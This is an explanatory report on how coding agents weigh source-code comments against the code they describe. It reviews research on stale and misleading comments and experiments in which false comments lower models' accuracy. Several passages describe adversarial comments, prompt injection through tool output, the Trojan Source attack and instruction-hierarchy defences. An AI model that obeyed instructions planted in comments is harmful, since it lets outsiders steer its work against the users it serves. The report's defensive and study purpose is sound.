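# How Coding Agents Should Weigh Code Comments Against the Code They Describe

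## What is a comment, and who reads it?

A comment is text in a source file that the compiler or interpreter ignores. Programmers write comments in ordinary language beside the code to tell whoever works on the program later what a function is for, why it has an odd line, or what must be true before anyone calls it. In *Listening to Programmers*, Padioleau, Tan and Zhou (2009) counted about 1.4 million comments in the operating systems Linux, FreeBSD and OpenSolaris, where they made up 23% to 30% of non-blank lines.

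The main readers of comments used to be other programmers. Now AI coding agents, which are language models that open files, edit code and run commands to finish a programming task, read them too. That raises a problem whenever a comment and its code disagree, as in this small Python function, which is the running example for the rest of this report.

```python
def find_user(users, user_id):
    # Returns None if the user is not found.
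    if user_id not in users:
        raise KeyError("no such user")
    return users[user_id]
```

The function raises an error when a caller asks for an unknown user, but according to the comment it returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The error stops the program unless the caller handles it.

### What the compiler throws away

The first stage of a compiler is the lexer, which splits source text into tokens, the smallest units of the language's grammar. *Lexical analysis*, a chapter of Python's reference manual, lists the kinds of token: names and keywords, numbers, strings, operators and delimiters, and a few that mark the ends of lines and changes of indentation. The lexer turns the last line of `find_user` into the keyword `return`, the name `users`, an opening bracket, the name `user_id`, a closing bracket and an end-of-line token. It produces no tokens for the comment. A comment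 starts at a hash character outside a string and runs to the end of the line.

Later stages work only on the tokens, so the comment cannot affect what the program does. A programmer could delete it or replace it with unrelated text, and `find_user` would behave as before. For the same reason, when a comment becomes false, the compiler reports no error and no ordinary test fails. As a small exception in Python, a comment in the first two lines of a file can name the file's character encoding, which the lexer uses to decode the text.

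Docstrings, the descriptions that programmers attach to a function, class or module, don't all fit the definition. A Python docstring is a string, usually in triple quotes, so the lexer passes it on as a token, and the interpreter stores it with the function for help tools to display. Javadoc, the Java counterpart, is a true comment that the compiler drops. Neither normally changes what a function computes, so "comment" will mean either one except where the difference matters.

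### What a language model receives

For a language model, tokens are words and pieces of words. Software splits the input into these tokens and replaces each with an integer that indexes the model's vocabulary. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The conversion keeps comments. Researchers have tried giving models code as trees or graphs, but most models take source code as text, according to *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026). The model then predicts each new token from all the tokens before it. When an agent has `find_user` in its input and has to write a caller, the comment "Returns None" and the code `raise KeyError` are both among those tokens, and both can influence the result.

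Models represent comments internally as a separate kind of text. In *Inside Out*, Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed (2025) trained simple linear classifiers on the internal activations of three open Qwen2.5 models, each with 32 billion parameters. The classifiers could distinguish inputs with comments from inputs without, and could also identify Javadoc, single-line and multi-line comments. The researchers then strengthened or suppressed this internal "comment" signal while the models translated, completed and revised Java code. Performance changed by between −90% and +67%, depending on the model and the task. The models were compressed copies, and newer models have since overtaken the originals, so the size of these changes may not carry over. Still, the results make it unlikely that the models skip comments the way a lexer does.

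### What comments claim

Zhai, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *CPC*, sorted comments into five kinds, with examples from the Java standard library.

| Kind | What it gives the reader | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What | The function's job | "Pushes an item onto the top of this stack." |
| How it is done | The method of working | "Shifts any subsequent elements to the left." |
| Why | The reason for the code or its design | "It eliminates the need for explicit range operations." |
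| How to use | Rules for callers | "This method can be called only once per call to next()." |
| Property | Facts that hold of the code | "This method is not a constant-time operation." |

Properties include preconditions, which must hold before a call, and postconditions, which hold after it. The comment in `find_user` is a postcondition. Mu and colleagues, as cited by Vitale and colleagues, found that over 66% of comments in the most popular Java repositories serve more than one of these purposes.

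This classification groups comments by subject, but an agent deciding whether to believe a comment needs to know what evidence could show it to be wrong.

A reader can check some comments by reading only the code they describe. For example, a comment on a list's `remove` method in the Java library reads "Throws IndexOutOfBoundsException if the index is out of range", and the method's code shows whether that is true. Padioleau and colleagues read 1,050 comments by hand and judged that software tools could exploit about half of them. Of that half, 4.7% described which return value signals an error, the same kind of claim as in `find_user`. C programmers need such comments because some functions report failure with a negative number, others with zero and others with a positive number.

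The code that a comment describes may include much more than the lines below it. Zhai and colleagues describe two Java methods that have identical bodies and write a single byte. The comment on one warns that the method will block, or wait, until the byte can be written. The same comment would be false on the other method, because the two call different versions of a further method and only one of those versions blocks. An agent that compared the comment with only the four lines below it could not tell whether the comment was true.

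Claims of intent are harder to check against the code. Vitale and colleagues give the example of a Python function that contains only `return sorted(list)`. It is correct if the programmer wanted a case-sensitive sort, but it has a bug if the programmer wanted to ignore case. They also imagine a function that averages a column of a spreadsheet file and crashes on empty cells. A model without comments might fix the crash by skipping those cells, but if the programmer meant them to count as zero, the averages would now be wrong without any error to reveal it. Both cases are thought experiments, but they show that a comment can supply facts about intent that the code alone sometimes cannot.

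Other comments make claims about things outside the file. In operating-system code, Padioleau and colleagues found comments recording that a hardware port is read-only, or that a variable counts memory in units of 128 MB. An agent may need the manufacturer's documentation to confirm the note about the port. *MESIA* (2024), a study of comments that add information the code does not show, quotes "caller must hold rwlock", which means the calling code must already have acquired a lock that keeps parallel tasks from interfering with each other. An agent can check whether the callers do this only if it has access to the whole project, not just the one file.

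Finally, some comments are instructions, which are neither true nor false. Programmers have long left them for each other, as to-do notes or directions to see a comment in another file, and more recently they have begun writing them for machines. *Commenting with Copilot* (2026) classifies students' comments as instructions to a language model, according to whether they give the result the code should produce, the steps it should take, or the reason for a constraint. Some of these comments are almost valid code. An agent has to decide whether to act on an instruction, and it can't decide that by checking the instruction against the code.

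### Stale, misleading and adversarial comments

This report uses three terms for bad comments. A stale comment was true when someone wrote it and became false when the code changed. Nie, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Natural Language Processing and Program Analysis for Supporting Todo Comments*, observe that developers often forget comments or let them go out of date as software evolves and teams reorganise. A misleading comment gives a false account of the code, whatever the writer intended. This includes every stale comment, as well as any comment that was wrong when it was written. An adversarial comment is one written to deceive or steer a reader, human or machine. It need not be false, since an instruction can steer an agent without asserting anything.

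A code-comment inconsistency is a case where a comment and its code cannot both be right. The term does not imply which of them is wrong.

These categories depend on history and motive, which aren't visible in the text. The same five lines could have come about in three ways. In the first, `find_user` once returned `None`, and a programmer later made it raise an error but forgot to update the comment. The comment is stale, and the fix is to rewrite it. In the second, the team wanted `None` all along and the programmer got the code wrong. The comment misdescribes the code but is right about what the function should do, so the fix belongs in the code. In the third, an outsider contributed the comment hoping that other people would write callers that crash.

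The code determines what the program does, but to learn what the program should do, an agent has to check the callers, which may test for `None` or catch an error, read the tests or the version history, or ask the person who assigned the task. When Padioleau and colleagues classified comments, they similarly went back to the last change to each one to understand why it was there.

Source code can also be written to deceive only human readers. In the Trojan Source attacks, disclosed in 2021, invisible characters made code look different on screen from what the compiler processed.

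### How a comment reaches an agent

A coding agent reads a program's source code through tool calls. In the loop that Bolin describes, the model receives a prompt and either answers or requests a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. The surrounding software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model stops asking for tools. When the agent opens a source file, the comments are part of the tool output. Each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, so a comment from a file opened early on is still in the input many steps later, until the software condenses the conversation to save space. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for another coding agent, describes one context window that holds the conversation, file contents, command outputs, system instructions and CLAUDE.md, a file in which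 a project's programmers write standing guidance for the agent.

The model needs some way to rank text from so many sources. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed training models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the usual order as system, then user, then conversation history, then tool. Under this ranking, a comment belongs at the bottom. This is meant to protect against prompt injection, where an attacker places text in material the model will read so that the model treats it as an instruction.

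OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, gives tool output no authority by default but lets users delegate some implicitly. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant for a new feature would expect it to follow the project's instruction files and "relevant code comments". OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the changes named in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not concern this rule.

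The hierarchy also ranks only instructions, so it doesn't help a model judge whether a comment is accurate. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction as a natural-language command that influences the model's behaviour, and privilege as the authority such a command gets from the trust placed in its source. "Returns None if the user is not found" is not a command. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* separates a message's instructions from its data, which the model processes without acting on it, and a false description of a function is data. A model could rank every instruction perfectly and still rely on the false comment in `find_user`. The ranking also doesn't distinguish the comment from the code, because both arrive in the same tool output and have the same rank, whoever wrote them.

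### Three policies

Suppose `find_user` raises an exception for an unknown user, but according to its comment it returns `None`. An agent that trusts the comment will write a caller that tests for `None`, and the program will crash at the first unknown user. Still, trusting comments takes little effort, and when a comment is right about intent, the agent learns something it could not have worked out from the code.

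An agent that checked comments against the code would find the `raise` statement and see the contradiction. But checking takes time, and the agent would still have to decide whether to fix the comment or the code. Checking also helps little with claims about intent or hardware, because the code contains nothing to compare them with.

Alternatively, the agent could treat comments as untrusted input, as a careful web application treats text submitted through a form. It would follow no instruction in a comment unless the user had authorised it, and would not rely on a comment as evidence that code is correct or safe. When writing a caller for `find_user`, it would handle the error because the code raises one. The drawback is that the agent would also disregard comments written in good faith, including the one above `return sorted(list)`, which may be the only record that the sort should ignore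 case.

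## How often are comments wrong, and is the code or the comment at fault?

Whether an agent should trust comments or check them depends partly on how often comments are wrong and on which is usually at fault when a comment and its code disagree. An agent can follow the code and rewrite the comment if the comment is nearly always at fault, but if the code is often at fault, doing this will delete comments that could have exposed bugs.

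### Do programmers update comments when they change code?

Nobody can read millions of comments to check whether they are true, so most studies use version histories. These record every commit, or saved set of changes to a project, and show whether programmers edited a comment and its code together. In *Analyzing the co-evolution of comments and source code* (2009), Fluri, Würsch and colleagues traced comments through successive versions of eight open-source and closed-source systems. In six of them, code and comments changed together in 90% of cases.

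The 90% is a share of comment changes, as Wen, Nagy and colleagues (2019) make clear when they restate it in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies*. It doesn't mean that programmers who change code also update the comment nine times in ten. Suppose a project's programmers change its code 1,000 times and its comments 100 times, and 90 of the comment changes come with a code change. The figure would be 90%, although at least 910 code changes came with no comment change.

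Fluri and colleagues also found an exception for changes to an API, the set of functions that a program offers to other programs. Programmers documented these changes only in a later revision. Until then, anyone who called the API and relied on its comments had an out-of-date description.

Wen and colleagues measured the share that the 90% figure seems to describe. They compared successive versions of every file in 1,500 popular Java projects, each with at least 500 commits. They compared the files as syntax trees, which represent code by its grammatical structure, and about 3.3 million commits yielded 1.3 billion small changes, each to a single element such as a name or an `if` statement. When programmers changed a method's code, they also changed the method's comments 7% of the time and the comment on the surrounding class 13% of the time. The researchers didn't know how much these two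 groups overlap, so they estimated that between 13% and 20% of code changes come with a comment change.

The share varies widely with the kind of change. Method comments changed along with 69% of changes to variable declarations, but with only 11% of changes to exception handling and 7% of changes to return statements. The last two are the kinds of edit that would make the comment in `find_user` stale, if a programmer replaced `return None` with a `raise` statement. (The match is loose, because the researchers counted only methods with one kind of change in a commit, and this edit combines two.)

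The remaining 80% or more of code changes did not necessarily all leave false comments behind. For example, a programmer who makes a loop faster has no reason to touch a comment about what the function returns. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat those changes only as places where an inconsistency could have started.

### When programmers edit a comment, was it wrong?

Another group of studies starts with commits in which a programmer edited the comment, and takes the edit as a sign that the old comment no longer fitted the code. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are your comments outdated?*, labelled changes from 22 Java projects this way. By their labels, adding or deleting a `while` loop made the comment outdated more than 45% of the time. Wen and colleagues found that changes to loops came with an edit to the method's comments only 6% of the time. Much of the gap probably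 comes from what each team counted. Huang and colleagues looked at whole loops being added or deleted, and included comments inside a method, which they matched to the few lines below them. Wen and colleagues included even small changes to a loop's syntax.

Labels of this kind are also often wrong. In *CCISOLVER*, Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025) drew 600 cases from a widely used dataset that labels a comment inconsistent if a programmer changed it along with the code. Two experienced programmers read each case, and a third settled the hardest disagreements. They found that the old comment contradicted the new code in 326 cases. In the other 274, or 45.67%, the old comment was still true. Most of those edits only added or removed detail, such as shortening "Removes the account with the primary key from the database" to "Removes the account from the database". The labels were wrong for 38%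 of parameter descriptions, 43.5% of return value descriptions and 55.5% of summaries of what a method does.

Using comment edits as labels therefore overstates how often a code change makes a comment false. It also misses the comments that matter most to an agent. If a programmer corrected a comment in the same commit as the code, an agent reading the current files won't see the old version. It will see the false comments that nobody corrected, which this method labels as consistent.

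Wen and colleagues searched the commit messages of their 1,500 projects for mentions of updated or outdated comments and read 500 of the matching commits by hand. Of these, 362 concerned comments, and in 113 of those the programmer had updated a comment about what the program does. The update only added explanation in 53 cases, followed a change in the program's logic in 25, and replaced a wrong description in 35. The researchers could not tell whether those 35 comments had become outdated or had been wrong when written, though at least one was wrong from the start because a programmer had copied it from another line that calculated an array differently.

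Some of these comments stayed wrong for a long time. In the Alluxio project, a comment referred to a variable by its old name for 20 days after a programmer renamed it. In Apache Cordova for Android, programmers converted a class to a different kind of structure in 2012 but didn't correct its description until 2013. A file in Apache Groovy carried the wrong licence notice for about four years. These are only examples, all from comments that somebody eventually fixed, so they can't show how long wrong comments typically last.

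### Do more bugs follow?

In *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*, Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues (2024) studied whether mismatches between comments and code are associated with later bugs in eight Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation. They used a standard algorithm to trace bug-fixing commits back to the commits that had introduced the bugs, then sampled those and an equal number of other commits. For each sampled commit, they found the methods that differed from their versions of the previous seven days and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judge whether each method's comment matched its new code.

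The study measured the association with an odds ratio, which is the odds of a bug in methods with inconsistent comments divided by the odds in the rest. The odds are the number of cases with a bug divided by the number without, so a ratio of 1 would mean no association. The ratio was 1.52 over seven days and 1.14 over 14 days. For the earlier of the two weeks alone, it was 0.95.

The paper says inconsistent changes are about 1.5 times "more likely" to lead to a bug-introducing commit, which overstates the first figure. In the paper's counts, 60% of the methods with an inconsistent comment belonged to bug-introducing commits, compared with 50% of the others. Both percentages are high because the researchers chose half the commits for having introduced a bug. A second set of totals in the paper gives a ratio of 1.42 instead of 1.52. The ratio also varied between projects, from 0.72 in one,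 where inconsistent comments went with fewer bugs, to 2.68 in another.

This association could arise because a false comment misleads the next programmer into writing a bug, or because a programmer in a hurry both forgets to update the comment and makes a mistake in the code. The second explanation fits somewhat better with how quickly the association fades, since a misleading comment should keep misleading people as long as it stays in the file. But the study can't show which is right. Its inconsistent group also includes comments that were already out of date before the seven days began, so it doesn't measure the harm from the moment a comment becomes false.

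Older work supports the same conclusion with a cruder measure. According to Radmanesh and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues studied FreeBSD, PostgreSQL and Eclipse and counted a change as inconsistent whenever code changed without its comment or a comment changed without its code. Adding these counts to statistical models of future bugs improved the predictions.

False comments cause some bugs, though the direct evidence comes only from individual cases. *iComment* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2007) describes a comment in Mozilla's browser code that told callers to release memory with the wrong command. Code elsewhere in the browser followed the comment and therefore had a bug. In a second case, two comments said that certain network functions always wait until their work is finished, but whether they wait depends on a setting. According to the Mozilla bug report, "numerous Mozilla developers"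 believed the comments, and some wrote "very wrong code" as a result.

### When they disagree, which is wrong?

The best-known count of whether the code or the comment was wrong also comes from Tan and colleagues. Their tool, iComment, turned comments into rules and looked for code that broke those rules. An earlier attempt by Tan, Yuan and Zhou, which relied mostly on keyword searches, used comments about locks to find 12 new bugs in Linux.

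iComment worked in four steps.

1. It collected comments about locks, or about which functions may call which, and kept those that seemed to state a requirement, with words such as "must" or "should".
2. A classifier, trained on a small hand-labelled sample, matched each comment to one of 12 templates, such as "this lock must be held before entering this function".
3. The tool filled in the names of the lock and the function from the grammar of the sentence and the code nearby.
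4. It followed the possible paths through the program and counted the places where the code kept the rule and the places where the code broke it.

The tool used a majority rule to guess whether the code or the comment was wrong. It calculated the share of places that followed the rule, out of all those where the rule applied. If the share was above a threshold such as 80%, the tool treated the comment as correct and reported the exceptions as bugs. If more than about 75% of the places broke the rule, it reported a bad comment, meaning one that was out of date or incorrect. So if nine of ten callers held the lock, the tenth probably had a bug, and if only two of ten did, the comment was probably wrong. If six of ten did, the tool reported neither. The researchers deliberately leaned towards blaming comments, reasoning that programmers test code before release but cannot test comments.

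The tool extracted 1,832 rules from Linux, Mozilla, the Apache web server, and Wine, which runs Windows software on other systems. It reported 98 mismatches. The researchers read each report along with the code and rejected 38 as false alarms. Of the remaining 60, they judged 33 to be bugs in the code and 27 to be bad comments. The programs' developers had confirmed 19 by the time of publication, 12 as bugs and 7 as bad comments.

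By this count, the code was at fault slightly more often than the comment. An agent that always trusted the code would have been wrong in 33 of the 60 cases, compared with 27 for one that always trusted the comment.

The wording of a comment gives little help in deciding whether the code or the comment is wrong. A comment in a Linux disk driver read "Caller must hold instance lock!", but one caller did not hold it. The Linux developers confirmed a bug and fixed the code. A similar comment in Mozilla read "Caller must hold cache lock when calling this", but a caller released the lock just before the call. In that case, the developer replied that the comment should have been removed.

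The majority rule also has a weakness, as the Mozilla cases show. It treats each caller as independent evidence of what the function should do, but the programmers who wrote the callers may have read the comment. If nine of ten callers of `find_user` test for `None`, the function may always have been supposed to return `None`, or nine programmers may have believed a false comment.

### Why the split varies

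The near-even total hides a large difference between the two kinds of comment that iComment checked.

| Kind of rule | Bug in the code | Bad comment |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a lock | 31 | 12 |
| Which functions may call which, and in what order | 2 | 15 |

Tan and colleagues do not explain the difference, but their remark about testing suggests a reason. A missing lock causes trouble only when two tasks happen to use the same data at the same time, so the bug can survive years of tests and ordinary use. A function called from the wrong place is more likely to fail every time and get fixed, so the remaining mismatches of this kind are mostly outdated comments on working code. If this is right, the odds for `find_user` depend on how much the function has been used. In a program that has run for years, an unwanted `KeyError` would probably have been noticed, so the comment is more likely to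 be wrong. Code written an hour ago has not had enough use to show whether the code or the comment is wrong.

The project also matters, though the numbers are too small to show how much. Linux accounted for 51 of the 60 mismatches, with 30 bugs and 21 bad comments, so the total mostly reflects locks in Linux in 2007. Mozilla had two bugs and four bad comments, Wine had one of each, and Apache had a single bad comment.

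How researchers search for mismatches can determine whether they find the code or the comment at fault. Tan and colleagues searched for code that broke a rule stated in a comment, so they could find faults in either. Wen and colleagues searched for commit messages about updating comments, so they found comments that needed updating. A programmer who resolved the same kind of mismatch by fixing the code would probably have described the commit as a bug fix, and the search would have missed it.

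The newer datasets have the same problem, so they can't replace the 2007 count. Zhong and colleagues define an inconsistency as a case where the code has changed and the old comment no longer describes it, so the fix is always a new comment. Their 326 real contradictions are useful for studying stale comments, but they can't show how often the comment was right about what the program should do and the new code was wrong. Huang and colleagues' labels have the same limit. An agent trained on such data would learn to treat the code as correct whenever the two disagree.

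iComment itself covered only a narrow range. Its templates had no place for return values, so it would have skipped the comment in `find_user`. It also left out comments that merely explain the code beside them, because the researchers expected those to be accurate most of the time and less harmful when they weren't.

### Are comments written by AI more reliable?

Language models now write many comments, but so far there is better evidence about the comments they can write on request than about those that end up in real projects.

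Guelman, Leal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments*, sampled 142 classes and 273 methods from Spring Boot, Spring Framework and Google's Guava, three large Java projects. They used only files newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised the original comments. GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote a comment for each class and method from the code alone, and two engineers compared it with the original.

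They rated 58.8% of the generated comments as equivalent to the originals or better, 21.4% as needing minor changes, 17.1% as needing major changes, and 2.7% as entirely incorrect. For one of the incorrect comments, the original said that the method always throws an exception and leaves the data unmodified. The generated comment mentioned the exception but also said that the method replaces all the values.

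The 2.7% is not the share of comments that contain a false statement, because the engineers compared each comment with the original and also gave low ratings to comments that left out important details. A mostly correct comment with one false clause could fall in any of the middle groups. Kang and colleagues looked specifically for inaccurate statements in generated comments and found some. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also several generations old, and Guelman and colleagues expected newer models to do better. They ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on the same code, but scored those comments only by how closely their wording matched the originals, which they found does not reliably match human judgement.

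A comment is also weaker evidence if a model wrote it from the code alone. Tan and colleagues could use comments to find bugs because a programmer's statement of a rule was partly independent of the code that was supposed to follow it. A model given only `raise KeyError` will presumably write "Raises KeyError if the user is not found", even if the team wanted `None`. The comment will match the code and won't reveal the bug. If the two disagree later, someone has most likely changed the code. If a model instead writes the comment from the user's request, the comment may record what the user wanted.

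In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) took yearly snapshots of eight projects, including Guava, Kafka and Pandas, from 2021 to 2025 and ran eight programs on them that try to detect machine-written text. In most projects, the share of comments that looked machine-written hardly changed.

That would be odd if the detectors worked well, because few programmers had access to such models in 2021. So Ji and colleagues warn against reading the early figures as real use. Their calibration data included 225 comments from files last modified before 2021, which they took to be human-written. The detector with the fewest false positives wrongly flagged 35 of these as AI-written, and the one with the most flagged 127. In the project Zap, three detectors flagged nearly every comment. We therefore can't tell from the study how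 many comments in these projects came from AI.

The researchers also did not check whether the comments were true. They sorted a sample of the flagged comments by subject, and most were either general explanations or notes on authorship and licences. At most 3% of the sampled comments in any project described how a function behaves towards its callers, which is the kind of claim that makes the comment in `find_user` dangerous.

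### How many comments are wrong at any one time?

None of these studies measured how often comments are false in a random sample from ordinary projects, but three of them contain figures that come close to that measurement.

| Source | Comments examined | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guelman and colleagues | Original Javadoc comments in three well-kept Java projects | 6% |
| Radmanesh and colleagues | Comments on recently changed methods in eight Apache projects | 6% or 11% |
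| Tan and colleagues | Rules about locks and calls in four programs | 1.5% |

Guelman and colleagues got their 6% figure while preparing the experiment, when two of them checked the original comments and replaced any that either found inaccurate. The figure's strength is that it comes from human readers, but the files were fairly new and came from Spring and Guava, which are among the most carefully maintained Java projects. The rate could be much higher in a neglected program.

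Radmanesh and colleagues report two sets of totals that disagree: one gives 6% and the other 11%. Both depend on classifications by GPT-3.5. On 1,000 pairs with hand-checked labels, the version they had trained for the task wrongly flagged about 5% of the consistent comments. If its error rate was the same on the Apache projects, a large part of the 6% or 11% would be false alarms. Half the commits had introduced bugs, which may also raise the figures.

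The 1.5% figure is 27 bad comments divided by 1,832 rules. It is probably too low, because the tool reported a bad comment only when most of the code broke the rule, and it dropped rules that the code it checked never followed.

Together, these figures suggest that a few in every hundred comments in maintained projects are inaccurate. That is a rough guess for Java and C, and none of the three sources covers Python. At 5%, an agent that reads 100 comments during a task would encounter about five inaccurate ones, though not all of them would be relevant to the task.

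There also appears to be no recent count of how often the code is at fault rather than the comment, and no count at all for comments about return values or exceptions. No measurement of how long stale comments last includes the ones nobody has fixed, and there is no error rate for the comments that current coding agents leave in the projects they work on.

The studies also don't measure how common adversarial comments are. Even an accurate count of honest mistakes would be a poor guide to adversarial comments, because an attacker can choose which file to put the comment in and what the agent will be doing when it reads the comment.

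## How do comments change what a language model makes of code?

If a few comments in every hundred are wrong, an agent that ignored all comments would avoid those errors but lose any useful information in the rest. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much accurate comments help a model and how badly false ones mislead it. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly on small or older models.

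### How much do accurate comments help?

Vitale and colleagues found that comments greatly helped models fix bugs. They collected buggy and fixed versions of 116,372 Java methods and trained two small models, CodeT5+ (220 million parameters) and DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion), to produce the fixed version from the buggy one. They trained each model once on code with comments and once on code without, then tested each trained model on both kinds of code. They counted a fix as correct only if it exactly matched the programmer's.

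| Model | Tested without comments | Tested with comments |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+, trained without comments | 3.26% | 3.73% |
| CodeT5+, trained with comments | 2.78% | 9.80% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, trained without comments | 5.57% | 7.90% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, trained with comments | 5.09% | 12.77% |

The scores are low partly because exact-match scoring counts other valid fixes as wrong. Comments helped every version, and accuracy rose up to threefold when a model had them in both training and testing.

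GPT-3.5, not programmers, wrote these comments. Only about a fifth of the methods originally had comments, and many of those were useless, such as the single word "Formatting" on a method called `format`. The researchers removed them and had GPT-3.5 write five sentences for each method, covering what it does, how, why, how to use it and what properties it has. GPT-3.5 worked from the fixed version because the researchers wanted to test the ideal case of a well-documented method. The comments were therefore mostly accurate, but they also gave away part of the answer, since a sentence about how the fixed method works may describe the line missing from the buggy one.

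The "how" sentences influenced the fixes most. Retrained without them, CodeT5+ still produced 91% more exact fixes than the version that had never had comments, but it lost a little over half of the original gain.

Comments that GPT-3.5 wrote from the buggy version only repeat the bug. Given these comments, the CodeT5+ model trained without comments scored 2.92%, slightly worse than the 3.26% it reached when given none.

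In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) looked more closely at which descriptions help. They wrote three small codebases by hand, each with an intended behaviour that the code did not enforce. One was an access-control engine that checked its rules in the order supplied and returned the first match. Only the description included the policy that rules have priorities and that "deny" beats "allow" when two priorities are equal. The researchers asked Flash-lite, a small model, to add a method that followed this policy. It failed all three attempts on each codebase without the description and succeeded every time with it. A description that only restated readable code made no difference.

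In a repeat of the access-control task, the model was given documentation from OpenWiki, a tool that describes codebases for agents. OpenWiki correctly reported that the engine processes rules in input order and ignores priority. The model failed all four attempts, as it had without documentation. The description was accurate, but the task depended on what the code was supposed to do.

On real software issues, extra descriptions did not help when the agent could read the source. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 33 of 58 tasks with only the issue report, and 29 when it also had a roughly eighty-word description of the relevant file. That difference could easily be chance. On 15 tasks from the Django web framework, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nine with the issue report, eight with a short description added and four with a full-length one. Arman and Molybog think a complete description of a readable file leads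 the agent to rewrite the file when a small edit would do. When they withheld the source, descriptions raised the average share of tests passed from 8% to 71%.

These results probably understate what programmers' own comments can contribute. Models generated the descriptions from the unfixed code, so the descriptions contained no independent information about what the programmer intended.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-QA-Bench*, tested comments and documentation that people had written. They asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions about ten well-known Python projects, with and without the projects' comments, docstrings and documentation files. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1. On 528 questions that the code alone could answer, the average score was 0.857 without the documentation and 0.864 with it. On 100 questions written from the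 documentation, the average was 0.860 without it and 0.931 with it.

The models could therefore work out much of the documented information from the code and its names. They also remembered some of it from training, since they averaged 0.629 on those 100 questions without seeing the project. The benefit might be larger for a private project the models hadn't seen in training. The experiment can't separate the effect of comments from that of documentation files, because the researchers removed both together.

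Comments also add to what an agent must read. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built pairs of repositories that behaved alike but differed in tidiness, and ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both. In one pair, the tidier repository had 8,205 more lines of comments, and the agent took in 1.2% more tokens there than in the messier one. Trivedi and Schmitt then cut the difference to 223 lines, mainly by deleting redundant comments such as section banners and paraphrases of the next line. After that, the agent took in 18.0% fewer tokens in the tidier repository, or 13.0% fewer after they adjusted for the shorter files.

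A second pair changed in the same direction, from 1.3% more tokens to 8.5% fewer. The sizes of these changes are uncertain, because repeated runs of a single task often differed by a factor of two or more. The comparison measured only how much the agent read, so it can't show what happens when comments are false. It suggests that redundant comments add tokens without saving the agent much reading elsewhere.

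### What did the first tests of false comments find?

In *Testing the Effect of Code Documentation on Large Language Model Code Understanding*, Macke and Doyle (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write unit tests for 164 short Python functions. A unit test runs a function on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value, so a passing test means the model predicted the result correctly. Without comments, 44.7% of GPT-3.5's tests passed. When each function had a comment taken from a different function, 22.1% passed. The same change lowered GPT-4's pass rate from 78.5% to 68.1%. Correct comments did not significantly change either model's pass rate compared with no comments.

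An off-topic comment taken from another function is a poor stand-in for the comment in `find_user`, which describes the right function but gets one detail wrong.

*CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used false text that was closer to the code. The researchers gave 17 models 1,279 questions, each about the output of a short Python program. They removed all existing comments, then inserted three types of false text, which GPT-4o drafted and the researchers checked. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

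| False text | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Comments on parts of the code, such as loops and return statements | 13.5 points |
| Similar messages in print statements | 13.3 points |
| A plausible but wrong hint about the result | 11.1 points |

Reasoning step by step reduced the damage. With false comments, the models lost 24% of their original score when they answered at once and 15% when they worked through the code first. With hints, the loss fell from 20% to 6%.

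Telling a model to ignore comments did little by itself. On the 479 harder questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 67.8% with clean code, 39.7% with false comments, and 41.8% with false comments and the instruction to ignore them. The instruction helped more when the model also reasoned step by step. The scores were then 92.1%, 70.2% and 82.1%, so false comments still lowered the score by ten points despite the instruction.

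Lam and colleagues also tested three models trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 lost at most 3.4 points to false comments or hints, but the hints more than doubled the length of its reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, answered all 479 harder questions correctly with clean code but lost 28 points when the questions contained false hints. The third, QwQ-32B, lost about a point, but on four questions its reasoning ran past 32,000 tokens. It calculated the right output, returned to the hint, checked its work repeatedly, and finally repeated "Hmm" thousands of times.

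Long reasoning therefore protected some models much better than others. These models are now old, but the experiment showed that a false comment can change a model's answer even when the code alone is enough to determine the right one.

### What happens when one detail contradicts the code?

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, studied smaller contradictions. They wrote three versions of each of 45 short Python functions. In the first version, the comment or the function's name agrees with the code. In the second, they made a small change to the wording that made it false, such as "even" to "odd". In the third, they kept the original wording and changed the code, for example from 0 to 1, which is how a comment becomes stale.

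Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then predicted what each function would output.

| Model | Words and code agree | Words changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

Accuracy fell by 39.7 points on average. Up to 49% of the answers to the contradictory versions matched what the misleading words implied. In several cases, a model followed the words more often than the code.

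The average is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary programs, because the researchers kept a pair of functions only if at least one of the four models had answered the consistent version correctly and then followed the misleading words in the contradictory one. A random sample of stale comments would probably produce a smaller drop.

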